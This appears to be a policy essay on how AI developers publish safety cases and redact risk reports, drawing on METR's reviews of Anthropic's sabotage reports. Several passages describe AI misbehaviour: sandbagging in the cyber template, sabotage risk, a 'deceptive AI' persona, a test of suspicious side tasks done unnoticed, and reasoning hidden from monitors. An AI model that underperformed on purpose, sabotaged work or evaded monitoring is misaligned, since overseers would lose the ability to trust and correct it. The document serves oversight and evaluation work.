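Researchers disagree about how to fill in the row on remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues want developers to put numbers on it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, deliberately chose a threshold in words, because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably and a number would suggest more rigour than exists. The reviewers' own argument gives this caution some support. They note that safety engineers typically ask for failure probabilities of around one in a billion where severe harm is possible, and that no known method can demonstrate such a low probability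 by testing a black box alone. A public sketch should therefore define the harm in numbers, which is easy, and give a probability only if it also shows where the probability came from.

### Keeping secrets out of the reasoning

A developer can fill in every row and still produce an unreadable document if secrets are scattered throughout the text. Structured notation helps prevent this. Goemans and colleagues use Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), which puts each claim in its own box, with evidence in separate boxes and arguments explaining how the evidence supports the claims. An argument may split a broad claim into parts or replace an untestable claim with a similar testable one. The assumption behind each step appears beside it as a side-claim.

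Their cyber template uses these pieces to build a chain from a fear to a test score:

1. A risk model names an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the AI system helps a technical non-expert to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
2. Proxy tasks turn the risk model into something testable. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a system to find a hidden string of text. One set covers finding weaknesses, and another covers exploiting them.
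3. An evaluation set-up fixes how the testing happens. People may work alongside the model, or the model may work alone as an agent, with or without hints.
4. The result shows whether the non-expert with AI help reaches the apprentice's score.

Developers don't have to test every attack. They start with the easiest risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

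A critic can challenge each link in the argument without seeing the task files. The side-claims are that the risk models cover the relevant risks, that the tasks resemble real attacks, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. In the template, the last claim can fail because the testers made too little effort or because the model deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. The template also lists defeaters, such as the possibility that the company's wish to launch leads testers to pick tasks that the model does badly.

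Suppose an engineer on the Heron project writes: "Heron is no use to a novice, because even with our retry tool it could not get past the login service using the flaw our supplier reported in March." That sentence mixes a claim with its evidence and a live security problem. If the developer blacks out the dangerous words, the reader learns almost nothing. In separate pieces, most of it can be public:

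- Claim: Heron does not enable a novice to exploit weaknesses as well as an apprentice could.
- Argument: failure on the private tasks stands in for failure against real company networks.
- Side-claim: the private tasks are no harder than the attacks they represent.
- Public evidence: Heron solved 1 of the 40 tasks.
- Restricted evidence: the task files and solutions, which cyber specialists can read.
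- Defeater: an attacker may have a better retry tool than the testers had.

The developer can test whether the reasoning has been separated from the restricted evidence by removing every restricted item, giving the rest to a colleague from another team, and asking for three ways the claim could be false. If the colleague can't think of any, the developer has probably removed the reasoning along with the evidence.

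Writers often skip the argument between a claim and its evidence. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in the cyber template, where the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan. Together these show at most that the developer would respond to a new kind of attack. The template lacks an argument that the response would come in time, and Goemans and colleagues list a late response among their own defeaters. Barrett and colleagues found the same omission in DeepMind's case. This omission matters far more in a partly public sketch, because when the evidence is secret the reader has only the claim.

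Separation has limits because sensitive information may be in the choice of risk models, near the top of the argument. Goemans and colleagues point out that some attack methods are not public for national security reasons. The developer can then publish a general claim, such as "the risk models include every method known to the national cyber agency", and ask the agency to confirm it. Readers have to trust the agency's confirmation, but they can see which step of the argument depends on it.

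### Dividing a case into modules

Large cases also need a coarser division, into modules. Goemans and colleagues treat their cyber argument as one of several safety cases that together would support an overall claim of safety. Others cover weapons and loss of control. Their diagram includes these neighbouring claims but marks them as out of scope. A developer could publish the cyber module in full and, for the weapons module, publish only the main claim, its assumptions and the names of those who have read the rest.

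Safety engineers often use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) for this. In GSN, claims are called "goals" and evidence is called "solutions". Strategies link the two, and context, assumptions and justifications have separate symbols. The modular extension of GSN adds the "away goal", a claim that appears in one module but is supported in another. An away goal is a good place for a boundary between public and restricted text, because the reader can see which claims in the public module depend on the restricted one.

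But a modular case can miss harms that involve more than one module. Barrett and colleagues note that DeepMind's framework covers misuse and misalignment separately and so omits the case of a person misusing a model that is also scheming. Feakins and colleagues object to a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. The cyber template includes a claim that the division covers all major risk domains and that the separate risks remain acceptable when added together. In a modular public case, this may be the most important claim to leave unredacted, since a reader of one module has no other way to judge the whole.

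### What test results leave out

A readable sketch may still rely on the wrong kind of evidence. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, complain that AI researchers borrowed the safety case but dropped much of the work behind it. In their view, most AI safety cases argue that a finished model is safe because the developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers can also point to design decisions throughout development that made a crash less likely. Barrett and colleagues similarly argue, in one of their counter-cases, that product tests cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation and its processes.

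Feakins and colleagues recommend starting from a hazard log, a running record of what could go wrong and what the developer did about it. Their example begins with a model that can provide information about weapons because its training data covered them. The developer cannot remove all of that data, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds further safeguards, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In their worked argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), each hazard has its own branch that sets out the controls used during development, at deployment and afterwards.

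Publishing this history is harder than publishing test results, because the training methods in it may be trade secrets. But a log entry can name the hazard, the kind of measure, its date and the person responsible without describing the method in detail. It is less clear whether such entries would reassure anyone, because AI developers often don't know which training choices prevent scheming, whereas aircraft engineers know which design choices prevent crashes. A public log would still reveal whether the developer had thought about a hazard before the final tests, which test scores cannot show.

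### Claims that nobody outside can check

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) objects to evidence that other researchers cannot re-examine. It argues that in most of machine learning, researchers must disclose more when a result is more important, but that this pattern often reverses for safety claims about frontier models, which it calls an "evidential inversion".

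Their proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but much of it would suit a public sketch. Authors would list every safety claim in an inventory. For each claim they would state which version of the model they tested, in what environment, with which surrounding components, and what remained uncertain. They would then place the claim in one of three tiers:

- Public: anyone can rerun the test, and the claim has full empirical support.
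- Controlled: qualified reviewers examine the material in confidence, and the claim has strong but qualified support.
- Restricted: nobody outside can examine the material, and the claim may serve only as background.

The rule for restricted claims is the most useful part. A developer may mention a secret test but may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release. It must narrow the claim to what others can check. The developer could keep Heron's safety margin because two academics examine the data behind it. Without their review, it would have to drop the margin and promise less, perhaps three months of safety instead of twelve.

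Being able to repeat a test does not make it a good test. DeepMind released its evaluations openly so other researchers could rerun them, but Barrett and colleagues still found that they provided little information about real deployment. Someone who reran the nine configuration tasks might get the same scores and learn nothing new about situational awareness. The inventory helps here only if authors also explain why the test measures what they claim it does.

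### Who can use the text

Companies, academics and civil society can each use a public sketch that meets the checklist in different ways. Another AI company can run the published tests on its own model, reuse the structure of the argument, and look for the same defeaters in its own case. If the sketch gives the reasons for its pass marks, the company can also check whether its own are more lenient.

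Academics can check citations, repeat experiments and look for counterexamples, as the DeepMind reviewers did. Specialists from older industries are especially valuable. The comparison with CrowdStrike required knowledge of how large software systems fail, but did not require access to Gemini.

Civil society groups may have more to say about what the developer is trying to prove than about test design. Goemans and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a normative question that must also account for benefits, and they leave it to others. A patients' group might ask why a threshold of 100 deaths excludes a fault that harms many people slightly. A union might ask whether the overseers in the diagram have time to read what they approve. Such groups can also watch for the events that are supposed to end the safety case and, if one occurs, ask publicly why the case is still in use.

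### Comments on British reactor designs

British nuclear regulators already run a system for collecting this kind of response. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency examine new reactor designs through a process called Generic Design Assessment. According to ONR guidance, the process applies when a company, normally the reactor's vendor, asks for an assessment before or alongside an application for a site licence.

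According to ONR's *Get involved*, the regulators encourage the company to publish detailed design information on its website and keep it updated. Anyone can then comment, directly to the company or through an office the regulators share. An older page from ONR and the Environment Agency adds that the company must respond, and that the regulators see both the question and the answer and can use them in their own work. According to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* (2025), people can comment throughout the assessment, until about four months before the regulators publish statements or decisions. The regulators also publish their assessment reports.

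ONR's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* allows for secrecy by defining a category of commercially confidential information that includes trade secrets. On the UK HPR1000 reactor's *Step 3* page, the company behind the reactor listed draft documents for comment, with a notice about commercially sensitive, export-controlled and sensitive nuclear information.

Public engagement has had mixed results. The Environment Agency's *Evaluation of consultation on GDA of Hitachi GE's UK ABWR* reviews public engagement on the UK ABWR reactor. Officials found that much of the feedback concerned particular sites or energy policy, which the assessment did not cover. They thought the engagement had helped openness and trust more than it had informed the assessments, partly because the content was so technical. *Common comment themes*, for the UK HPR1000 reactor, also reports a number of comments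 outside the scope.

An AI developer could copy the process without waiting for a law. It could publish the sketch, open a comment period that closes well before the decision, reply publicly, and record what it changed. The duty to reply is the most important part to copy, because in the DeepMind review the company only had a chance to comment on the reviewers' draft. But the nuclear experience suggests that an open invitation alone won't produce many technical defeaters. The developer, or preferably an independent funder, should also pay a small team to do what Barrett's team did. Four person-months of work costs little compared with training a frontier model.

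### Whether criticism discourages publication

Barrett and colleagues worry that public criticism might make developers less willing to share their safety cases. Developers do have an incentive to share less. DeepMind published an argument clear enough to attack and received 20 defeaters, while a company that publishes a few reassuring paragraphs gives reviewers nothing specific to challenge. Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for its clear structure and open evaluations and said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field, but a hostile headline writer could easily leave that out.

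Vishwarupe and colleagues answer a similar objection to their own proposal. They argue that companies already mix public reports with confidential disclosure, and that a company that can't show its evidence even to confidential reviewers can make a narrower claim. Readers would also learn something about the claim from the company's refusal. This reply is persuasive for conference papers, because researchers want the prestige of peer review and will accept some conditions to get it. A company gets no such reward for voluntarily publishing a sketch on its website, so it can just stop publishing.

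Neither group offers evidence of how often criticism has this effect. Withholding criticism would be a poor remedy anyway, since the reason to publish is to find faults. Reviewers can make their criticism less damaging by separating three complaints that readers tend to confuse: that a claim is false, that the evidence for it is weak, and that the public text omits something the company may have. Most of the problems Barrett's team found are of the last two kinds. The team also recommends that the organisation, not named employees, be the author of any case that supports a deployment decision, so that criticism falls on the organisation that made the decision. Critics should spend at least as much effort on companies that have published nothing.

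## Redacting a safety document and accounting for the gaps

Readers can complain about an omission from a public text only if they can see that something is missing. Heron's developer has logged its reasons for withholding or altering nine items, but the public reads only the sketch. The sketch therefore has to show where the missing material belongs, why the developer removed it and how much of the argument depends on it.

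The best-documented attempts to redact a safety document and account for the gaps come from Anthropic, which publishes risk reports that make a case for how large the risks from its models are. In March 2026, Williams and Freund observed in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the Centre for the Governance of AI blog, that no other frontier AI company gave structured explanations for its decisions to proceed.

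### Five steps for each cut

1. Mark the cut where it occurs, and give the rough length of the missing passage.
2. State the reason for that particular cut.
3. Fill the gap with replacement text that describes the missing information and names the claim that depends on it.
4. Keep the full version, and be able to prove later that nobody has altered it.
5. Have someone outside the company compare the two versions and publish the findings.

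Marking each redaction where it occurs lets readers limit their doubt to one step of the argument, whereas a notice at the front of the document that "some text has been redacted" makes them doubt every page equally. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gives this reason for the practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, confirmed that Anthropic had marked all its cuts in place, which gave the public some assurance that the rest of the text was intact.

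The length of a redaction matters because a missing number and a missing chapter should worry readers to different degrees. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report gives section 7.7 only as "Appendix redacted", without its subject. The next appendix starts on the same page, so readers can't tell from the list whether the company removed a paragraph or thirty pages.

A short label such as "intellectual property protection", which Anthropic used for several cuts in a later report, is the bare minimum for a reason. Saying who would do what with the information is better because a critic can then dispute the reason. For example, the reason might be that competitors could copy a method for filtering training data.

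The replacement text takes the most work. Heron's developer could put a black bar over the data behind its safety margin and leave readers to guess. Or it could write this:

> We have redacted one page of data and a graph because they are a trade secret. The data show how much new prompts and tools raised the scores of our earlier models in the year after release. The 12-month limit on this safety case depends on them. Two academics without ties to our competitors have read the page, and their statement is in the appendix.

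This paragraph reveals nothing useful to competitors, but a critic can learn from it that the margin comes from older models and ask whether Heron will improve faster than those models did.

Anthropic appears to have skipped this step for one incident in its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had a Claude model review a section of the report and published the model's criticisms. One was that Anthropic had fully redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, although it could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair, which is stronger evidence than the review itself because the model was assessing its own developer, a conflict of interest acknowledged in the review. An abstracted version could have described what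 the model did, how staff noticed and whether it happened more than once, without naming the systems involved.

Replacement text can also reveal too much. Heron has an unfixed flaw in the block that stops customers from retraining it, and a note reading "redacted: flaw in the retraining block" would direct attackers to it. The developer can instead write that it has withheld the details of one known weakness in a safeguard, that a government agency has them, and that it will publish them after fixing the weakness. Readers still learn that the safeguards are weaker than the rest of the text suggests.

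Whoever redacts the document should delete the sensitive text from the public file. A black rectangle drawn over text in a PDF often leaves the text underneath, where anyone can copy it.

California's SB 53 requires developers to keep the full versions of the documents it covers for five years. But a safety document goes through many drafts, and a company may later be unsure, or dishonest, about which draft matches the public one. Publishing a hash of the full version with the redacted text solves most of this problem. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file, and changing even one comma in the file produces a different string. A regulator or court that later receives the full version can recompute the hash to see whether anyone has changed the file. If the developer has redacted only a number, an outsider could try numbers until the hash matches, so the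 developer should add a long random string to the full version before computing the hash.

For the last step, the outsider needs both the full text and the final public text. Anthropic gave METR both for the pilot. The check can still be weaker if it happens before the public text is final. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Opus 4.6. It expected the public version to resemble the later one in content, "though not necessarily in exact wording", and promised a new review if any change affected its opinions. That is sensible for judging an argument, but for redactions someone should also compare the texts after publication, since even one deleted sentence may be important.

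### METR's four criteria

METR judged the redactions in both reports by the same four criteria. The criteria seem to have come from Anthropic, because METR says in the pilot review that they were in the request it received. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, now sets the same four criteria for all external reviewers.

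The pilot report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. The second report made a similar argument for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers its 3 March version. METR agreed with the main conclusion of both reports.

| Criterion | Question | Pilot, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, March 2026 |
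|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the developer remove, and how much? | Small cuts on data filtering, training, differences between model generations and the state of internal research | Five passages, each with a footnote |
| Justification | Do the published reasons fit the passages? | Yes: risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity | Yes, with reservations about the wording of two labels |
| Balance | Do the cuts weigh the company's legitimate interests fairly against society's interest in transparency? | Yes | Yes, but part of one passage could be public at little cost |
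| Materiality | Do the cuts bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Two sets of details were material to METR's assessment | The redacted text had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

A redaction can pass some of these tests and fail others. The data behind Heron's safety margin is rightly secret, but the 12-month claim would be unsupported without it, so the developer should give readers a summary and also arrange an outside check.

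In the pilot, for example, one of Anthropic's main claims was that Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks. Anthropic supported this partly by arguing that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but the draft redacted the information Anthropic had used to rule out such a jump. It also redacted details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4, which readers would need to judge whether a report written mainly about Opus 4 also applied to its successor.

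Anthropic gave METR some details of the difference between Opus 4 and 4.1, and an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" used to train Opus 4. Effective compute is the amount of computation that would have been needed to reach the same performance with some fixed set of algorithms. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise both the details and the estimate, and the final report disclosed that METR had received them. Anthropic kept the estimate itself secret, which METR thought was appropriate.

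Readers of the final version still can't check that Opus 4 was only a modest step up, but they know that a figure exists, which claim it supports and who has seen it. METR disclosed that its agreement about Opus 4.1 rested on redacted information. A rough range for the increase in compute would have told the public more, though it might have helped competitors work out how Anthropic trains its models.

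METR's test of materiality is worded too narrowly, because it covers only redactions that are material to the reviewer's "substantive disagreements" with the report. If a secret figure convinces the reviewer that the developer is right, there is no disagreement, so on a literal reading the figure is immaterial, even though the verdict depends on it and public readers cannot see it. In the pilot, METR read the criterion more broadly and reported the redactions that were material to its assessment of the claims, including a claim it agreed with. Other reviewers should do the same, but it would be safer to reword the criterion to cover redactions that are material to the public reader's conclusion.

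### Labels and balance in the Opus 4.6 report

Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as its reason for four of the five cuts in the Opus 4.6 report. METR considered the labels appropriate overall, because most of the passages did concern intellectual property. One of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth cut to "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons".

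Someone who sees only the label "public safety" on a redacted passage might look for a biologist to read it when it needs a security tester. A company can avoid such mistakes by giving a passage two labels when it has two reasons for redacting it.

Redactors commonly remove more than they need to. METR remarked, for example, that Anthropic could release some of one passage with little downside. Removing a whole paragraph is quicker than going through it phrase by phrase, but it removes the harmless sentences along with the sensitive ones. In Heron's case, the harmless part would be the number of earlier models behind the safety margin, which helps readers judge the strength of the evidence without revealing anything about unreleased tools.

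Balance is the hardest of the four criteria to judge. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) sets a demanding standard, withholding commercially sensitive information only where disclosure would have no "commensurate public benefit". The Opus 4.6 report repeats this standard. METR found that disclosing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk.

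METR is better placed than almost anyone to make that judgement, since it has read the passages and has no product to protect. But it can only estimate what other people would have done with those passages. The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case drew one of their best objections from a faulty update to Windows machines, which few people would have predicted. A reviewer who is unsure about the benefit of disclosure should probably assume it is somewhat larger than it looks.

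### What never got into the document

All four criteria apply only to text that somebody wrote and then removed. Suppose Heron's developer had hired a second testing team, Heron had solved three of the 40 private tasks in that team's runs, and the developer had never mentioned those runs in any draft. The public sketch would have no redaction mark for them. A reviewer who compared it with the full version would not find the omission and could truthfully attest that every redaction was proper. The public would still believe that Heron had solved only one task.

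That is an omission, and the Opus 4.6 review suggests that omissions can matter more than redactions. Besides the full report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included those answers in its report. The five redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, but the private answers changed several of its verdicts:

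- METR had raised a significant issue about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. It reduced the issue to a minor one after Anthropic shared more about an automated scan of those tasks. It also learned that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them, which a basic human check partly made up for.
- METR dropped a minor objection altogether. Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models, and METR had wanted to know why. Anthropic explained the cause privately.
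- Anthropic disclosed that one experiment, on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable at this than the report stated.

The last item shows that companies also omit facts that would help their case, since knowing the missing fact made Opus 4.6 look safer. It left METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in the other experiments, and a public reader without the fact could make neither adjustment.

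METR marked the objections it had dropped because of private correspondence with Anthropic. This is useful because the public can tell which of METR's verdicts depend on that correspondence, even though it still doesn't know what Anthropic said.

### A section with no redactions

Omission played a larger part in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers one section of the February 2026 report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The section contained no redactions on which Anthropic wanted comment, but it relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs that AI progress was speeding up, and a staff survey that the report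 only summarised. Again, METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

The survey was the main evidence. Sixteen employees judged, among other things, whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. It had disclosed in a separate document that five of them at first gave answers that implied a higher risk. The company had then followed up with those five.

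METR learned the other details of the survey in private. The lowest risk that employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a unanimous result was compatible with any probability from zero to almost 50%. Employees read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and the table with the key question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could push people towards lower answers. One of the five employees never directly answered the key question, and Anthropic counted the missing response as a negative one, which METR (2026) called a significant issue in its original review.

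This information greatly affects how much the survey can prove. None of it was dangerous to publish, and it is hard to see how a competitor could profit from the wording of a questionnaire. METR judged the published evidence inadequate and wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the missing answer.

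The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. This section has none and the Opus 4.6 report has five, but that alone doesn't show that this section is more open. Critics who judge openness by counting redactions give companies a reason to leave awkward material out of the first draft.

### Accounting for omissions

A document that included everything would be unreadable, so the developer needs a rule for what to leave out. The simplest rule is that the document must at least mention all evidence against a claim, however weak the developer thinks it is, but may omit supporting evidence that the claim doesn't rest on. Under this rule, the Heron sketch would have to mention the second testing team but could omit a fourth public benchmark that agreed with the other three.

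The rule depends on the authors' honesty and memory, and they may have forgotten a result or explained it away. A developer can support the rule with an evidence register, which lists every test, survey and incident report that the decision-makers or the authors used and notes whether the document includes, summarises or omits each one. The register can be confidential, but the reviewer receives it with the full text and comments on the exclusions as well as the redactions. In the pilot, METR used something similar, a checklist on which Anthropic confirmed assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on, but the answers are not public.

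For a survey, the developer should publish the questions, the possible answers, the number of people who gave each answer, and any changes after follow-up. More generally, the developer should treat a summary of unpublished evidence like a redaction, and explain what the full evidence consists of, why it isn't included and who has read it.

No procedure will catch an executive who keeps a result out of both the document and the register. The staff who produced the result are the most likely to notice, so they should read the finished section and have a safe way to object.

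### Section 3.5 of Anthropic's policy

Until July 2026, Anthropic marked its redactions without any explicit duty to do so. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July, turned the practice into a commitment. Under section 3.5, Anthropic will publish a public version of each Risk Report and aim to minimise the redactions in it. It gives four grounds for redacting:

- legal compliance, which includes export controls, national security restrictions and contracts with third parties;
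- intellectual property, which includes trade secrets and other confidential business information;
- public safety, where someone could use the information to cause harm;
- the privacy of individuals.

The company will disclose the existence of each redaction. It will also "aim to give a brief justification", which in many cases will be "very high-level".

This covers the mark and, less firmly, the reason, but section 3.5 does not mention replacement text or how long the company must keep the full version. The reasons "include but are not limited to" these four, so the section does not rule out redacting to avoid embarrassment. It treats a contract with a third party as a sufficient reason, whereas SB 53 does not accept a contract alone for the documents it covers. The section also does not repeat the promise in Anthropic's individual reports to weigh commercial secrecy against public benefit.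 A company could fully comply with section 3.5 and still publish a document much less useful than the ones Anthropic has released so far.

Section 3.6 requires Anthropic to obtain an external review when a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree" with the company, because the redactions hide information that a reasonable safety researcher would find important. This is a better definition of materiality than the one in the four criteria, because it is based on what a public reader can assess. But the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, decide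 whether a report meets it. Williams and Freund complained that under version 3.0 Anthropic itself "decides what to redact", with independent review only under narrow conditions.

The definition also covers only redactions. If Anthropic left the same important information out of the report from the start, the report would not count as significantly redacted and would not trigger a review. A separate section limits omissions by requiring a Risk Report to document any considerations "material to our risk analysis", but no outsider has to verify that the report does so.

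Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy loosens one internal check. The company must now show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance. It says some information may be both material to the risk assessment and too sensitive to circulate widely, which is plausible for a growing company. But the policy relies on employees who have read the full report to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer employees can now do so.

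Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an external review of any Risk Report. The blogger Zvi (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not requested one for the August report and should at least do so next time. He found the 186-page report moderately reassuring and was impressed by how many of its own mistakes Anthropic had disclosed, but added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Without an outside review, readers have no good way to test that presumption.

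Anthropic has sometimes promised more than its policy requires. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, it promised to ask every reviewer with access to the redacted text, internal or external, whether the redactions were appropriate. The reviewers' answers are only advice, though. If a reviewer says part of a redacted passage should be public, Anthropic can still keep it redacted.

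### When the author does not decide alone

European medicines regulation handles this differently. Under Policy 0070, in force since 2015, the European Medicines Agency publishes the clinical reports that companies submit when they seek approval for a medicine in the EU. These reports describe how the company tested the medicine and what happened to the patients, and much of the information is commercially valuable. The company may propose to redact whatever it considers commercially confidential, but the agency considers clinical data generally not confidential, so the company has to justify each proposal in writing. The agency then accepts or rejects each one.

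This arrangement removes several of the problems in Anthropic's system. An official who has read the passage can reject a vague label, and a company gains little by proposing too many redactions. The agency already holds the full reports for its decision on the medicine, so the company can't lose or quietly revise them. The agency's scientists also expect certain trials and analyses in every application, so they are much more likely to notice when one is missing. There is no comparable agreement on what a complete AI risk report contains.

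The agency can insist on this because companies need its approval to sell their products. METR has no such power over Anthropic. The nearest equivalent in AI is the European Commission's AI Office, which receives nearly unredacted Model Reports from developers that sign the Code of Practice. The Code does not require the office to approve cuts in the public summaries. Adding that task would only modestly extend the work the office already has to do, but it would need staff who can distinguish trade secrets from information that is merely embarrassing.

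A developer could imitate part of the system without waiting for a regulator by agreeing that an external reviewer's rulings on commercial redactions are binding, subject to appeal to a second reviewer. The developer could keep control of cuts made for public safety, because releasing that material by mistake might do lasting harm to the public. Under that agreement, Anthropic would have had to publish the part of one Opus 4.6 passage that METR thought could be public, if the cut was one of the four commercial ones.

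## Letting outsiders inspect what stays confidential

To judge a developer's redactions, outsiders need to read the missing passages, and to judge an argument, they need to see the evidence for it. A developer that wants either kind of review has to choose who the reviewers are, what they see, how they check it and what they may publish. A bad choice about publication can undermine the other three, because if reviewers see everything but need permission to publish, the public may hear only from those who were satisfied.

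### Choosing the reviewers

For sensitive collaborations, AISI proposed inspection by several parties with different expertise. Rival companies, universities and civil society groups all employ people who could do this, but each poses a different problem for the developer.

Engineers at rival AI companies know where such systems tend to break, but the developer is keeping its trade secrets from their employers. Competition law can also be an obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests borrowing an arrangement from company mergers, where a buyer may need to read a competitor's confidential files. The buyer appoints a "clean team", whose members read the files but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. A competitor's engineer could examine the unfixed flaw in Heron's safeguards on the same terms, and then not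 work on her employer's coding products for a while. The developer has no need to take this risk with its trade secrets.

Academics usually have no product to protect, but they need to publish. A university researcher who gives the developer a veto may spend months on work that never appears, and the developer could use the veto to block the most important findings. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October 2026, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets. An academic can reasonably accept a short delay and the removal of specific confidential details, but should refuse any clause that gives the developer control over the conclusions.

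Most civil society groups lack the money and security to inspect confidential material themselves. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that even a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. METR can afford such work because donors have backed it heavily, with commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page. A patients' group or a union has neither comparable funding nor secure computers. It could still send questions to a technical reviewer, who would answer them publicly as far as the confidentiality agreement allows, so the group would not need to hold any confidential material.

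In practice the developer also picks its own reviewers, which gives the reviewers a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties to the company. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies cannot choose an auditor for its leniency, and a cooling-off period for people who move between the industry and auditing. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out such reviews, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the problems well but would also benefit from a larger market for audits.

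### METR's pilot review, step by step

METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 is a good model because METR described in unusual detail how it did the work. The review began on 20 August 2025, and METR published it on 28 October, after both organisations had revised their texts several times.

Anthropic first gave a small METR team the full draft, along with the planned redactions and replacement text. The team could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel, but initially could not share them with the rest of METR. Anthropic also gave METR sample data from its alignment tests, the internal evidence for its conclusion that Opus 4 had not passed a higher danger threshold for autonomy, and a draft review of the report by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team. It let METR talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early version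 of Opus 4. An internal review is especially useful to share because outside reviewers can quickly see where the company's own critics had doubts.

METR then asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, made up of ten assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. For each one, Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain its answer. Among them were these:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce an ability relevant to its danger thresholds.
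- The model did not do so much computation between one visible piece of text and the next that it could reason about complex matters without leaving a trace.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught it.
- METR's access to the model was good enough to draw out roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen internally.
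- Anthropic had held back nothing that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

The last of these guards against omissions. A company can leave a bad result out of its report without lying, but it can't truthfully confirm that assumption while hiding the result. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers or say whether Anthropic had confirmed every assumption.

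A checklist still relies on the company to answer truthfully, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. If their accounts differed from the official one, something was wrong. Anthropic openly asked on Slack for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By publication, METR had done only one interview, in which it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is very weak evidence, particularly since someone with a grievance might not volunteer through a company channel. The method is sound, but it would be much stronger if the reviewer picked ten people from a staff list and interviewed them.

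METR also asked for more detail on five subjects:

1. How Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors. Anthropic supplied evidence. METR considered testing the monitors on its own collection of model misbehaviour, but dropped the idea because those examples did not match what the monitors were looking for.
2. A "deceptive AI" persona that Anthropic had seen in early versions of the model, and what it had done about it. Anthropic supplied evidence on this too.
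3. How Anthropic had calculated the increase in effective compute between models. Anthropic explained its method in stages, but METR could not directly verify the estimates.
4. How much training pressure Anthropic had put on the model's written reasoning.
5. Whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage risks.

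### What changed because METR asked

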